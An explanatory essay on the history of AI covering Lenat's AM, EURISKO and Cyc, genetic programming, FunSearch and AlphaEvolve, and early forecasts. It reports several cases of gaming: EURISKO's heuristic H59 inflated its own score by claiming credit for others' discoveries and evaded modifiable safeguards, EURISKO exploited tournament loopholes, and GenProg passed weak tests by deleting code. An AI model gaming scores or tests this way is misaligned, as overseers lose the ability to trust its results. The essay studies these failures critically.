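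Lenat also had a new explanation of AM's success, based on how it represented concepts. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) gave representation a "crucial and unique role", and *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) had already set out the reasoning in detail. Many mathematical concepts have very short definitions in Lisp, so a small change to one definition often produces another useful concept. For example, AM could get a sensible new concept by replacing "set" with "list" in its definition of a set of sets. As AM continued, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them rarely produced anything worthwhile.

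This explanation makes AM's success look much less general, because it depended on a lucky match between Lisp and elementary mathematics. Haase pointed out that AM had produced only a special class of collections, and that Lenat himself connected them to numbers when he named them. Haase also found that AM used CANONIZE, a heuristic that recognised a few simple changes to lists, only once. The collections of Ts had no internal structure for the heuristic to work on again.

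Nobody had properly tested the competing explanations. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that more than ten years after AM, researchers still didn't understand why it had worked. He suspected that AM's operations for creating concepts generated a space so full of interesting mathematics that neither the heuristics nor the Lisp definitions mattered much. He cited Weimin Shen at Carnegie-Mellon, who had applied a set of operations by brute force and rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more. If Dietterich was right, AM had searched an unusually easy space, and its heuristics would help little in harder ones.

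### EURISKO and its fleets

If AM had stalled because it lacked new heuristics, the obvious remedy was a program that could discover them. Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976. It treated each heuristic as a concept like any other, so heuristics could modify one another. At first the results were terrible, because many heuristics contained more than a page of Lisp and almost any change broke them. Lenat divided the code among dozens of specialised slots, which reduced the average piece from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce useful heuristics.

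In one case, EURISKO generalised a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions. The new version appeared relevant more often but never was, so EURISKO deleted it. EURISKO then created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in this way, and kept records of how well they worked.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game with a national tournament in which players designed fleets of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten possible values each, which allows about 10^50 designs. Lenat entered 146 concepts describing the game, along with a conventional fleet of about 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet's design, simulated battles between the versions and turned the differences between winners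 and losers into new design rules.

EURISKO's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of EURISKO's ships and five of the enemy's, leaving 81 against 15. The second left 70 against 11. The enemy had one ship left after the fourth exchange and none after the fifth.

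In one of EURISKO's simulated battles, a tiny lifeboat survived because nothing could hit it, so the program added a similar small, fast ship to its fleet. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, this ship could stay in the battle while the others withdrew for repairs, after which the battle would start again. The opponent surrendered without fighting. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. According to LessWrong, an online forum where writers discuss AI risk, the organisers then said they would cancel the competition if Lenat entered again.

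These victories came from exploiting loopholes. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that few of the discoveries would apply to real naval design. He thought EURISKO's lack of common sense had helped it, because it started with few assumptions about what a good fleet looked like.

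Lenat also did much of the work. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, and about every 12 hours he removed heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone. The split is only his estimate, but even by his account, the tournaments don't show a program improving without help.

In other subjects, EURISKO helped find a compact design for a three-dimensional circuit but found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Its general weak methods, such as hill-climbing, rarely produced anything useful, and Lenat usually found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for each new situation.

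### Self-improvement and its bugs

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited until he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture. This raised its worth because EURISKO rewarded heuristics for the discoveries credited to them. Lenat found this kind of problem hard to prevent because the rules could modify any safeguard he wrote. He finally set aside a small part of the code that the rules could not modify.

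Another heuristic was to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. This heuristic happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted, which solved the problem.

EURISKO later became an example in debates about whether an AI could improve itself faster and faster. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, described it as a genuine attempt at self-improvement that stalled because each improvement led to too few others. One commenter on Hacker News remembers Yudkowsky also saying that Lenat should have seen some chance of a "hard takeoff", a sudden runaway improvement, when he first ran EURISKO. The commenter was recalling this years later, so it is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky said.

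Lenat's own account gives little sign that EURISKO was close to runaway self-improvement. He had put its control code in a form that it could modify, but its changes always caused bugs. It also depended on him to remove bad heuristics. The heuristic H59 is stronger evidence of another danger, that a program able to alter itself may raise its score without getting better at its task.

For decades other researchers couldn't examine EURISKO because Lenat didn't share the code. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding both programs in 2023 in an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The files had been password-protected until Lenat's death that year. Another enthusiast has since run EURISKO almost unchanged, which confirms that the program existed and worked, but repeating the tournament results would also require reproducing Lenat's daily editing.

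### The case for Cyc

A person had to give EURISKO new concepts and heuristics for every subject it worked on. By 1987 Lenat had a third explanation for why his programs had stalled. They needed, in words Dietterich quotes, "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine". Consensus reality meant things that almost everyone knows but hardly anyone bothers to say, such as that water flows downhill. Lenat had once considered EURISKO's lack of common sense an advantage, but he now saw it as the main obstacle.

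Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984, and Lenat worked on it at MCC, the American research consortium. Lenat and Feigenbaum made the fullest argument for it in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). They started from the knowledge principle, and thought that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many narrow tasks and that adding about as many again would take a program most of the way to expert performance.

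This could not explain how people cope with unfamiliar situations, so Lenat and Feigenbaum added the *breadth hypothesis*. It holds that acting intelligently in unexpected situations often requires falling back on more general knowledge or drawing an analogy with a distant subject. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, look for a "leak" as if electricity were water, or turn the device off and on. They contrasted this with an imaginary program for diagnosing skin diseases that concluded a rusty car had measles.

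They also proposed that intelligence requires no undiscovered, sophisticated reasoning method. In their view, methods of reasoning were themselves pieces of knowledge, and a program could choose among them as it ran. If all this was true, building general intelligence would mainly require writing down enough knowledge. But they acknowledged that there was less evidence for the breadth hypothesis than for the knowledge principle.

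A program might get much of its common sense by reading instead of having people write it by hand, but reading requires common sense too. To understand "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", a reader has to know that people fly in planes and statues generally don't. Lenat and Feigenbaum also used a version of Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen. They estimated that a writer assumes readers know hundreds of thousands of such things, and perhaps a few million.

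Lenat therefore planned to "prime the pump", as he later put it (Lenat 1995), by having people write roughly a million axioms by hand. He expected that Cyc would then know enough to understand ordinary text and could learn the rest by reading. Yuxi Liu, in an essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), writes that Lenat also expected Cyc to carry out scientific experiments on its own.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith replied in 1991 with "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". He thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had jumped from very general principles to the details of building a database, without a theory of what knowledge is or how symbols get their meaning. He also argued that meaning depends on how a system uses its symbols and on the system's situation. For instance, "the meeting starts in ten minutes" is useful only to someone who knows which meeting it refers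 to and what time it is. On this view, a large encyclopedia of true statements would still lack much of what an intelligent agent needs.

Smith's objection counts against the claim that stored statements are enough for intelligence, but it doesn't show that they would be useless. Lenat's more limited prediction, that a million axioms would enable Cyc to learn by reading, could be tested in practice.

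### What happened to the predictions

Lenat expected Cyc to move from relying on hand-written knowledge to learning by reading in the mid-1990s. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, written in the late 1980s, he predicted that Cyc would cause a renaissance in machine learning, and that other researchers would consider him a learning researcher again in the second half of the 1990s. In *CYC* (1990), Lenat and Guha reported progress after five years and argued that the project might finish in another five.

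Work on Cyc continued for decades. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, and finds no evidence that the system is generally intelligent. Lenat had originally planned a million axioms, about one-thirtieth of that number. The units may not be exactly comparable, since an entry can be a simple fact or a complicated rule, but Cyc had far exceeded its planned size and still could not learn most of what it needed by reading.

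Cyc found some customers. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that Goldman Sachs used it for monitoring. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the company Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and Cyc was supposed to find suitable patients and explain each choice. The developers had to add new information to Cyc and build a new interface for this, so its common sense hadn't removed the need for knowledge engineering in each new subject.

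Outsiders had few opportunities to test Cyc, which Liu blames on the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that took over the project from MCC. The Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt visited in 1994 with a long list of everyday questions and found that Cyc was far from able to answer most of them. About ten years later, in a competition called Project Halo, three teams encoded part of a chemistry textbook, and chemists marked their programs' answers to exam questions. Cycorp's entry scored lowest. The exam tested chemistry more than common sense, but Cycorp's large store of general knowledge had given it no obvious advantage in learning a new subject.

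Cyc also had difficulty reasoning with so many rules, the same problem QA3 had faced on a far smaller scale. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to consider the search for correct inferences the main problem. The problem persisted, and Cycorp's list of publications includes papers from 2016 to 2018 on controlling search in very large stores of common sense and identifying useful lines of inference.

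Lenat died on August 31, 2023 (Erdem, 2023, *Douglas B. Lenat*). Wolfram, who built a different kind of computer system for answering questions, wholeheartedly agreed with him that AI needs a lot of knowledge about the world. Cyc encodes this knowledge as logical statements from which a program draws conclusions, an approach that Wolfram said Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

LLMs have since provided direct evidence about the order of Lenat's plan. In 1995 Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve sentences like the one about the pen, and that a program first had to know something about boxes and pens. LLMs start with no hand-written axioms, and they learned from text much of the common sense that Lenat wanted.

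## Can simulated evolution write useful programs?

Lenat had to weed out EURISKO's bad heuristics by hand about every 12 hours. Researchers working on simulated evolution used an automatic test instead. Their computers generated candidate programs, ran each one, kept the best and varied them to produce the next batch. The method is a search through possible programs, and several of its pioneers expected it to lead to intelligent machines.

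### Turing and Friedberg

Alan Turing suggested evolutionary search in 1948 as one of three routes to machine intelligence, as Koza (2010) recounts in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*. A machine would look for a good combination of genes, "the criterion being the survival value". The other two routes were searching by logic and building on knowledge that people had already accumulated.

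In 1950 Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. The first machine was unlikely to be good, so an experimenter would see how well it learned and then try another. Turing compared the machine's design to hereditary material, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter can think about which change to make. Koza points out that Turing did not imagine a population of machines, or offspring that combine features of two parents.

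Richard Friedberg, a medical student at Harvard, ran an early experiment in automatic programming at IBM in the summer of 1957. He was interested in machines that could translate languages, practise a profession or direct an organisation. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he argued that people must either reduce such activities to an exact science or develop a machine that "can do things without being told precisely how". He thought this goal was very distant, and said he was about as close to it as the first person to notice paper sticking to a comb had been to discovering radio.

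Friedberg used an IBM 704 to simulate a much simpler computer called Herman, whose programs had 64 instructions. One task was to read two bits and store a 1 if both were 1, and a 0 otherwise. A "Learner" routine tried many programs and scored the instructions that could occupy each location, favouring the one most often present when a program succeeded. Friedberg reported "limited success". Herman learned some very simple tasks, but Minsky noted that it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have.

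Minsky gave two reasons. The first was that the Learner changed one instruction at a time and, as in hill-climbing with small steps, most changes left the score unchanged. Minsky called this the *mesa phenomenon*, after flat-topped hills with steep sides. The second was *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which parts of a program are responsible for its success. An instruction that stores the answer in the right place is useless until other instructions calculate that answer, so at first it appears mostly in programs that fail. Minsky argued that credit belongs to groups of instructions that work together, but Friedberg's scheme scored each instruction separately.

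In a second round of experiments, the machine improved but still did slightly worse than chance. Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959), in *A Learning Machine*, compared versions with and without scores for individual instructions and concluded that the scores could help learning. Minsky disagreed. He thought the changes had only made the search more random, which would bring its results closer to chance. The clearest success came in an experiment without the scores, in which the researchers split a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order of difficulty.

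### Fogel, Holland and Cramer

Lawrence Fogel, an engineer at General Dynamics in San Diego, had larger expectations. From 1961 he ran a research programme to "generate artificial intelligence" by simulating evolution, according to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel*. In their 1966 book, *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution*, he and two colleagues defined intelligent behaviour as the ability to predict one's environment and turn each prediction into a suitable response, given some objective.

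Fogel therefore evolved machines that made predictions. Each was a *finite state machine*, which has a fixed set of internal states. When it reads a symbol, it predicts the next symbol and moves to another state. A mutation might change a prediction, redirect a move or add a state. Fogel's programme tested parents and offspring on the sequence so far and kept the better predictors. Fogel, Angeline and Fogel later wrote that the method "was first offered as an alternative method for generating artificial intelligence".

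Fogel's son David continued the work. According to the San Diego Reader's *La Jollan David Fogel invented Blondie*, he and Kumar Chellapilla evolved a checkers player, Blondie24, in about 2000 that could beat 99% of its opponents on a gaming website. Evolution set the numbers in a neural network that scored positions, and a conventional look-ahead search used those scores to choose moves. David Fogel contrasted Blondie24 with IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, which he called brittle because it could only play chess. Blondie24 itself could only play checkers, although the method could be reused for other games.

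John Holland of the University of Michigan introduced the method now usually called the *genetic algorithm*. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually written as strings of bits, and combines pairs of good ones. Suppose the score is the number of 1s. The parents 11110000 and 00001111 each score 4. Joining the first half of the first parent to the second half of the second gives 11111111, which scores 8, whereas a single-bit mutation could raise a parent's score by at most 1.

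Holland also had a partial answer to the problem of credit. The string 11110000 fits the pattern "starts with 11", the pattern "ends with 0" and many others. Each of its eight positions can be part of a pattern or not, so the string fits 2^8 = 256 patterns, and testing it gives a little evidence about all of them. Over many tests, groups of bits that work well together should spread. This works best when the bits in a group are close together, because a random cut is less likely to separate them.

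The subtitle of Holland's 1975 book, *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, includes the phrase "applications to biology, control, and artificial intelligence". This presents the theory as useful to AI, whereas Fogel had made the much stronger claim that he had a way of generating AI. Holland did discuss evolving computer code. Nichael Cramer attempted this in the mid-1980s, though his paper's title described the aim only as "the Adaptive Generation of Simple Sequential Programs". One of his test problems was multiplying two numbers.

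### How genetic programming works

John Koza, a former student of Holland's who taught at Stanford, developed *genetic programming* into a widely used method. His 1992 book claimed that virtually all problems in AI and machine learning "can be recast as a search for a computer program", and that genetic programming could carry out that search successfully. Only the second claim was a real forecast. The first is nearly true by definition, since a program is what AI researchers are trying to produce, and it leaves open how hard the search is.

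Programs are awkward to represent as bit strings. If a computer cuts the text "x × (x + 1)" in the middle, it may get "x × (x", which it can't run. Koza represented programs as *expression trees* instead. Each operation is a point in the tree, with its inputs on branches below it. The tree for (x × x) + 1 has "+" at the top, with "x × x" on one branch and "1" on the other. Cutting off any branch removes a complete expression, so another complete expression can take its place.

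A run goes as follows:

1. A person chooses the building blocks, such as the operations + and × and the values x and 1, and writes a test of *fitness*, which measures how well a program performs.
2. The computer generates a population of random trees, often thousands of them.
3. It runs every program and calculates its fitness.
4. It selects parents, favouring the fitter programs. One common method picks a few programs at random and takes the best of them.
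5. It produces a new generation, mainly by *crossover*, which replaces a branch of one parent with a branch of another. It copies some programs unchanged, and it may apply *mutation*, which replaces a branch with a new random one.
6. It returns to step 3 until a program passes the test or time runs out.

Suppose the target is x² + x + 1, and the fitness test compares each program's output with the target at x = 0, 1 and 2. The total error is the sum of the three differences.

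| Program | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 3 | 7 | |
| First parent: x × (x + 1) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Second parent: (x × x) + 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Child: (x × (x + 1)) + 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Crossover makes this child by replacing "x × x" in the second parent with the whole first parent. Mutation could also have solved the problem, for instance by replacing the 1 in the second parent with "x + 1".

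Each parent has five points where crossover can cut, so there are 25 ways to move a branch from the first parent into the second. Four produce a correct program, eight leave the error at 3, and 13, more than half, make it worse. None reduces the error to 1 or 2, so even in this tiny example there is no gradual path to the answer.

The example is small enough for exhaustive search. The correct child has three operations, and these building blocks can form only 640 trees of that size. But they can form about 1.4 × 10^22 trees with 20 operations, so finding a much larger program requires guidance from the fitness test.

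### Koza's human-competitive results

Koza wanted to judge the method by a standard from outside AI. He called a result *human-competitive* if it met any one of eight criteria. A result could qualify by matching or improving on a patented invention, matching a finding from a peer-reviewed journal, or deserving a place in an archive kept by experts. It could also qualify by being publishable in its own right, equaling the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, or matching something that counted as an achievement when it was first discovered. The other two criteria were solving a problem of "indisputable difficulty" and holding its own in a contest against people or human-written programs.

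In 2003 the total was 36, according to *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*. Fourteen of these duplicated or infringed 20th-century patents, six duplicated or infringed patents issued after the start of 2000, and two were patentable new inventions. By 2010 Koza knew of 76 results from many research groups, in fields such as antennas, lenses, quantum computing and software repair.

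The standard was less demanding than its name suggests. One entry on the 2010 list is a simulated robot soccer program that ranked in the middle among 34 human-written programs. A result could also qualify by reinventing something engineers had known for eighty years.

The evolved filter that matched a 1917 patent shows what the method could do and what it needed. It was a low-pass filter, which lets low-frequency signals through and blocks high-frequency ones. Each program in the population was a set of instructions for building a circuit from a simple "embryo", often just one modifiable wire, by adding components or splitting a connection into parallel branches. The computer then simulated the finished circuit and measured how closely its output met the specification.

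The best circuit in the first random generation had a single capacitor connecting the signal to ground. Capacitors conduct high frequencies more easily than low ones, so this removed some of the unwanted high frequencies. It was a poor filter, but later generations could improve on it. The best circuit of the whole run had seven sections arranged like the rungs of a ladder, each with a capacitor to ground and an inductor, which resists high frequencies, in the path of the signal. This design met the specification and infringed the patent that George Campbell of AT&T had obtained in 1917.

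According to Koza, the first useful circuit was so simple because a single component has far fewer ways to go wrong than several. A random circuit with two capacitors and two inductors would work only if all four were in suitable places and had compatible values.

### More computing, more inventions?

Koza attributed much of the progress to faster computers. His own group used five systems between 1987 and 2002.

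| Computer | Years | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments Lisp machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The results also became more advanced. The Lisp machine handled toy problems, the Parsytec matched inventions patented in the 20th century, and the Pentium system matched six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001. The two new inventions came from much longer runs on the Pentium system, one lasting almost 29 days. They were improved controllers, which keep a machine or industrial process at a desired setting, and they received a US patent in 2005.

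This is suggestive, but the number of results did not rise steadily with speed, and the group was gaining experience and improving its software at the same time. The table can't separate those effects from the hardware's.

Koza nevertheless predicted "an increasing flow" of human-competitive results, and more impressive ones, as computers improved. Each of the six recent circuits had taken about 80 hours. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the same run would take about 48 minutes after ten years and half a minute after twenty. (Koza mistakenly printed 48 seconds for the last figure.) He expected genetic programming to produce ever more complex designs automatically, but did not forecast general intelligence. An introduction to evolutionary computation in IEEE Spectrum (2000) had gone further, saying the field might "fulfill the dream of artificial intelligence", meaning a computer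 that could learn on its own and become expert in any chosen area.

The annual Humies awards, given for human-competitive results, offer a rough check on the forecast. *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners* (Kannappan, Spector and colleagues, 2014) lists 42 winners from 2004 to 2013, of which 22 used genetic programming. Ten of the 22 won in the first two years and only 12 in the next eight, although computing power would have grown about fortyfold over those eight years at Koza's rate. The list shows no sign that faster computers led to more such results. The decline doesn't prove that results became less frequent, though, because the early contests could draw on a backlog of older work and the organisers give only a few prizes a year.

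### How much did people supply?

Evolution produced designs that the researchers had not built into the system. Koza describes twelve runs, six on circuits and six on lenses, that each produced a design matching what a patented invention could do. Only two infringed the patents. The other ten met the same specifications in a different way. Some used the patent's scientific principle in a new arrangement, and others didn't resemble the original at all.

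Koza also argued that the building blocks required little expertise. For lenses, his group used the standard table in which optical designers list each surface's curvature, material and distance from the previous one. Someone could copy that format without knowing how to design a lens.

That is a good argument about the building blocks, but most of the expertise was in the fitness test. To score a lens, the computer had to trace rays of light through it using a simulator that contained the relevant laws of optics. For most results on Koza's list, simulation took more than half the computing time. A person also had to decide what counted as a good lens or filter and express it as a number. GPS had needed people to define its problems in a similar way.

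Koza recommended genetic programming where good simulators exist, where an approximate solution is acceptable, and where people have "no idea how to program a solution" but the objective is clear. Many engineering problems meet those conditions, but most everyday programming tasks require exact results, such as a correct bank balance.

The Humies show a similar pattern. Kannappan and colleagues classify about half of the winners as design and only four as programming. In one of the strongest other winners, from pure mathematics, Lee Spector and colleagues evolved expressions that compute particular functions in small algebraic systems, and beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either the time taken or the length of the expression. Spector and Moshe Sipper, who had won eight of the awards between them, co-wrote the analysis with Kannappan, so the praise comes from insiders.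 But a computer can check such an expression exactly, so this result is hard to dispute.

### Where genetic programming gets stuck

Programs tend to grow during a run without getting better, a problem called *bloat*. For example, the expression (x − x) × T is zero whatever T is, so a program can add it to its answer without changing its output. If T is large, most crossovers will cut inside it and do no harm. A program with a lot of useless code is therefore more likely to have children that still work, and the useless code spreads. Researchers limit the size of programs or penalise long ones, but a strict limit can also remove material that would have been useful later.

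A small change can break a useful program. In the correct program (x × (x + 1)) + 1, changing the last "+" to "×" makes the answer 1 too low and raises the error from 0 to 3. In a longer program, changing one operation can spoil every calculation that depends on it. Crossover makes this worse because a branch that worked in one program may receive different inputs in another, or feed its answer into a different calculation.

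Fitness tests often give little guidance. Suppose the task is to decide which whole numbers from 1 to 100 are prime. There are 25 primes, so a program that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time. Many programs with part of a divisibility test will score lower than that until several other parts are in place, so selection will remove them. This is Minsky's mesa phenomenon again. A population and crossover allow larger changes than Friedberg's machine could make, but a larger change helps only if the new program scores higher.

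Spector and colleagues developed one partial remedy, *lexicase selection*, which judges programs on one test case at a time instead of adding up their errors. It puts the cases in random order, keeps the programs that do best on the first, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one remains. In the earlier example, (x × x) + 1 is exactly right at x = 0 and would win whenever that case came first. A program that handles one difficult case can therefore survive even if its average performance is poor.

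A program can also pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. The expression x³ − 2x² + 3x + 1 matches the target at x = 0, 1 and 2, but at x = 3 it gives 19 instead of 13. Adding more tests reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

This weakness affected one of the best-known programming results. GenProg repairs software by evolving changes to an existing program. It deletes statements or copies them from one place to another, and uses the program's own tests to measure fitness. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each, and the work won a Humie. In 2015 Zichao Qi and colleagues examined the repairs and found that only two were correct. Many others had passed weak tests by deleting the part of the program causing trouble.

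### Benchmarks and code generators

In 2015 Thomas Helmuth and Spector published 29 problems from introductory programming courses to test evolved programs on ordinary coding. They chose the problems as a realistic challenge for the field. One is to print a piece of text with every space replaced by a line break, and return the number of other characters. The problems involve loops, text, lists and decisions, and a solution must give exactly the right output on examples that were not used to evolve it. Their system, PushGP, solved many of the problems in at least some runs, but it failed on several in every run.

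"Choose Your Programming Copilot" (2022), by Dominik Sobania, Martin Briesch and Franz Rothlauf, compared genetic programming with GitHub Copilot, an early code generator based on an LLM. Copilot received a short description of each problem in English, while genetic programming received many examples of inputs and correct outputs. The two solved similar numbers of benchmark problems, but Copilot answered within seconds, while an evolutionary run could take hours. Genetic programming also needed someone to prepare its large set of examples, and the code it produced was often bloated and hard to read. Sobania and colleagues concluded that genetic programming was not yet mature enough to help programmers in practice.

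Genetic programming and LLMs scored similarly on small exercises, but LLMs had more potential. Within four years, they were writing the enormous machine-checked proofs about open-source libraries that Anthropic and Theorem published, and nobody has evolved anything comparable from random expression trees. Genetic programming starts each run with only its building blocks, whereas an LLM has already learned from a vast amount of human code how loops work, what variable names usually mean and which steps tend to follow one another.

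This comparison doesn't show that evolution is worse for problems where there is no human code to learn from and a simulator can test the results. An LLM asked for an unusual antenna may give a plausible design that performs badly, so somebody still has to test it and try others. Researchers therefore began to combine LLMs with evolution.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, used an LLM in place of random crossover and mutation. One of its tasks was to find large *cap sets*, which are collections of points with no three on a line. Each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and the coordinates wrap around, so that 0 follows 2. In eight dimensions there are 3^8 = 6,561 points and about 10^1,975 possible collections, far too many to check.

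The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that gives each point its priority. The system repeatedly showed the LLM two of the better functions found so far, asked for an improved version, ran the result, and stored it with the size of the cap set it produced. It kept separate populations of programs to prevent the search from settling on one idea too early, and periodically replaced the weakest populations with copies of programs from the stronger ones.

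FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points; the largest previously known had 496. It needed on the order of a million LLM samples per problem. Most samples were useless, but the evaluator could reject them automatically, and the final program was short enough for mathematicians to read and learn from.

AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025 and used stronger LLMs from Google's Gemini family. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of perhaps 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve could change whole files of hundreds of lines in various languages. It also gave the LLM much more information, including the results of earlier attempts, and typically needed thousands of samples instead of millions.

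AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (tables of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 7 multiplications for 2-by-2 matrices, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

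The programs were useful outside mathematics too. One evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered about 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Another program sped up a calculation used to train Gemini by 23%, which reduced the total training time by about 1%. These are modest percentages of very large costs.

### What selection adds to a language model

DeepMind tested the parts of AlphaEvolve by removing them one at a time, on matrix multiplication and on a problem about packing spheres. Without evolution, the system kept giving the LLM the same starting program, so it couldn't build on its own discoveries, and its results were clearly worse. Results were also worse when the researchers removed the detailed background from the prompt or used only a smaller LLM. On these two problems, both the quality of the LLM's proposals and the accumulation of improvements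 mattered.

In 2024 Rui Zhang and colleagues compared several evolutionary systems with repeated sampling from an LLM, using nine LLMs and four problems in heuristic design. Selection generally helped, but how much it helped varied greatly with the problem and the model. But in "Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution" (2026), Gideoni and colleagues found that simple ways of sampling programs from an LLM matched or beat elaborate evolutionary systems on mathematical bounds, machine learning competitions and the design of AI agents. How people set up the problem and what knowledge they put in the prompt mattered more than the evolutionary search.

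These findings are compatible. If an LLM can reach a good solution from the starting program in one step, many independent attempts will find it and selection adds little. But if a solution requires several improvements, each of which makes sense only after the previous one, a system that keeps its partial successes has an advantage. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from an evolutionary system's final score unless they compare it with the score from independent attempts using the same resources.

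Some successors in 2026 applied the same approach to older AI methods, as Gestrin and Seipp did with planning heuristics. Other researchers changed the LLM that proposes the programs. AlphaEvolve's LLM stays the same throughout a run, and its discoveries are kept only in the stored programs and prompts. In "Learning to Discover at Test Time" (2026), Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues continued to train an LLM while it worked on a problem, so that successful attempts changed the model itself. Their system improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote faster code for graphics processors.

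All these systems still need a score that a computer can calculate. Cap sets suit them because a program can count the points and check that no three lie on a line. A request such as "make this software easier to use" has no equally reliable score. Another LLM can supply one, but evolution will then favour whatever that LLM rates highly, even when the rating is wrong.

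## How wrong were the early forecasts, and why were they made?

Several founders of AI predicted when machines would match the human mind, and most of their dates passed decades ago. Most people who built search programs, including the inventors of A*, made no forecast about general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, found the original text of many of the founders' forecasts. Some were as bold as their reputation, but others read differently in context.

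### Four predictions from 1957

Simon announced the best-known forecasts at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version of the speech, says that Simon gave it but both men were responsible for its content.

Their listeners used mathematics to help organisations make decisions. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from the talk, in which Simon contrasts well-structured problems with ill-structured ones. People can state well-structured problems in numbers and solve them by known methods, while ill-structured problems include tasks such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Most of an executive's important decisions are ill-structured, and Simon said that heuristic programs could now begin to handle them. He admitted that successful examples were "still very few".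 They included the Logic Theorist, a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and a computer that designed small electric motors. He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | True by 1996 on a generous reading, and beyond dispute by 2026 |
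| A computer will write music that critics consider to have considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Most psychological theories will be computer programs or statements about them | Has not happened |

The chess prediction came true after 39 and a half years, about four times as long as Simon allowed. The date for the theorem prediction depends on what counts as fulfilling it. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but people had supplied the conjecture. The music prediction is hard to score because critics disagree. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon said a competent judge had found the results interesting. Psychologists now use many computer models, but they still state most of their theories in words or statistics.

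Simon's broader prediction, that machines would match the range of the human mind "in a visible future", had no date. Muehlhauser thinks this and the ten-year predictions together suggest that Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades.

### Simon, Good and Minsky in the 1960s

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this sentence without the passage around it, which is about jobs. Simon expected people to keep a *comparative advantage* in work that required dealing flexibly with rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services.

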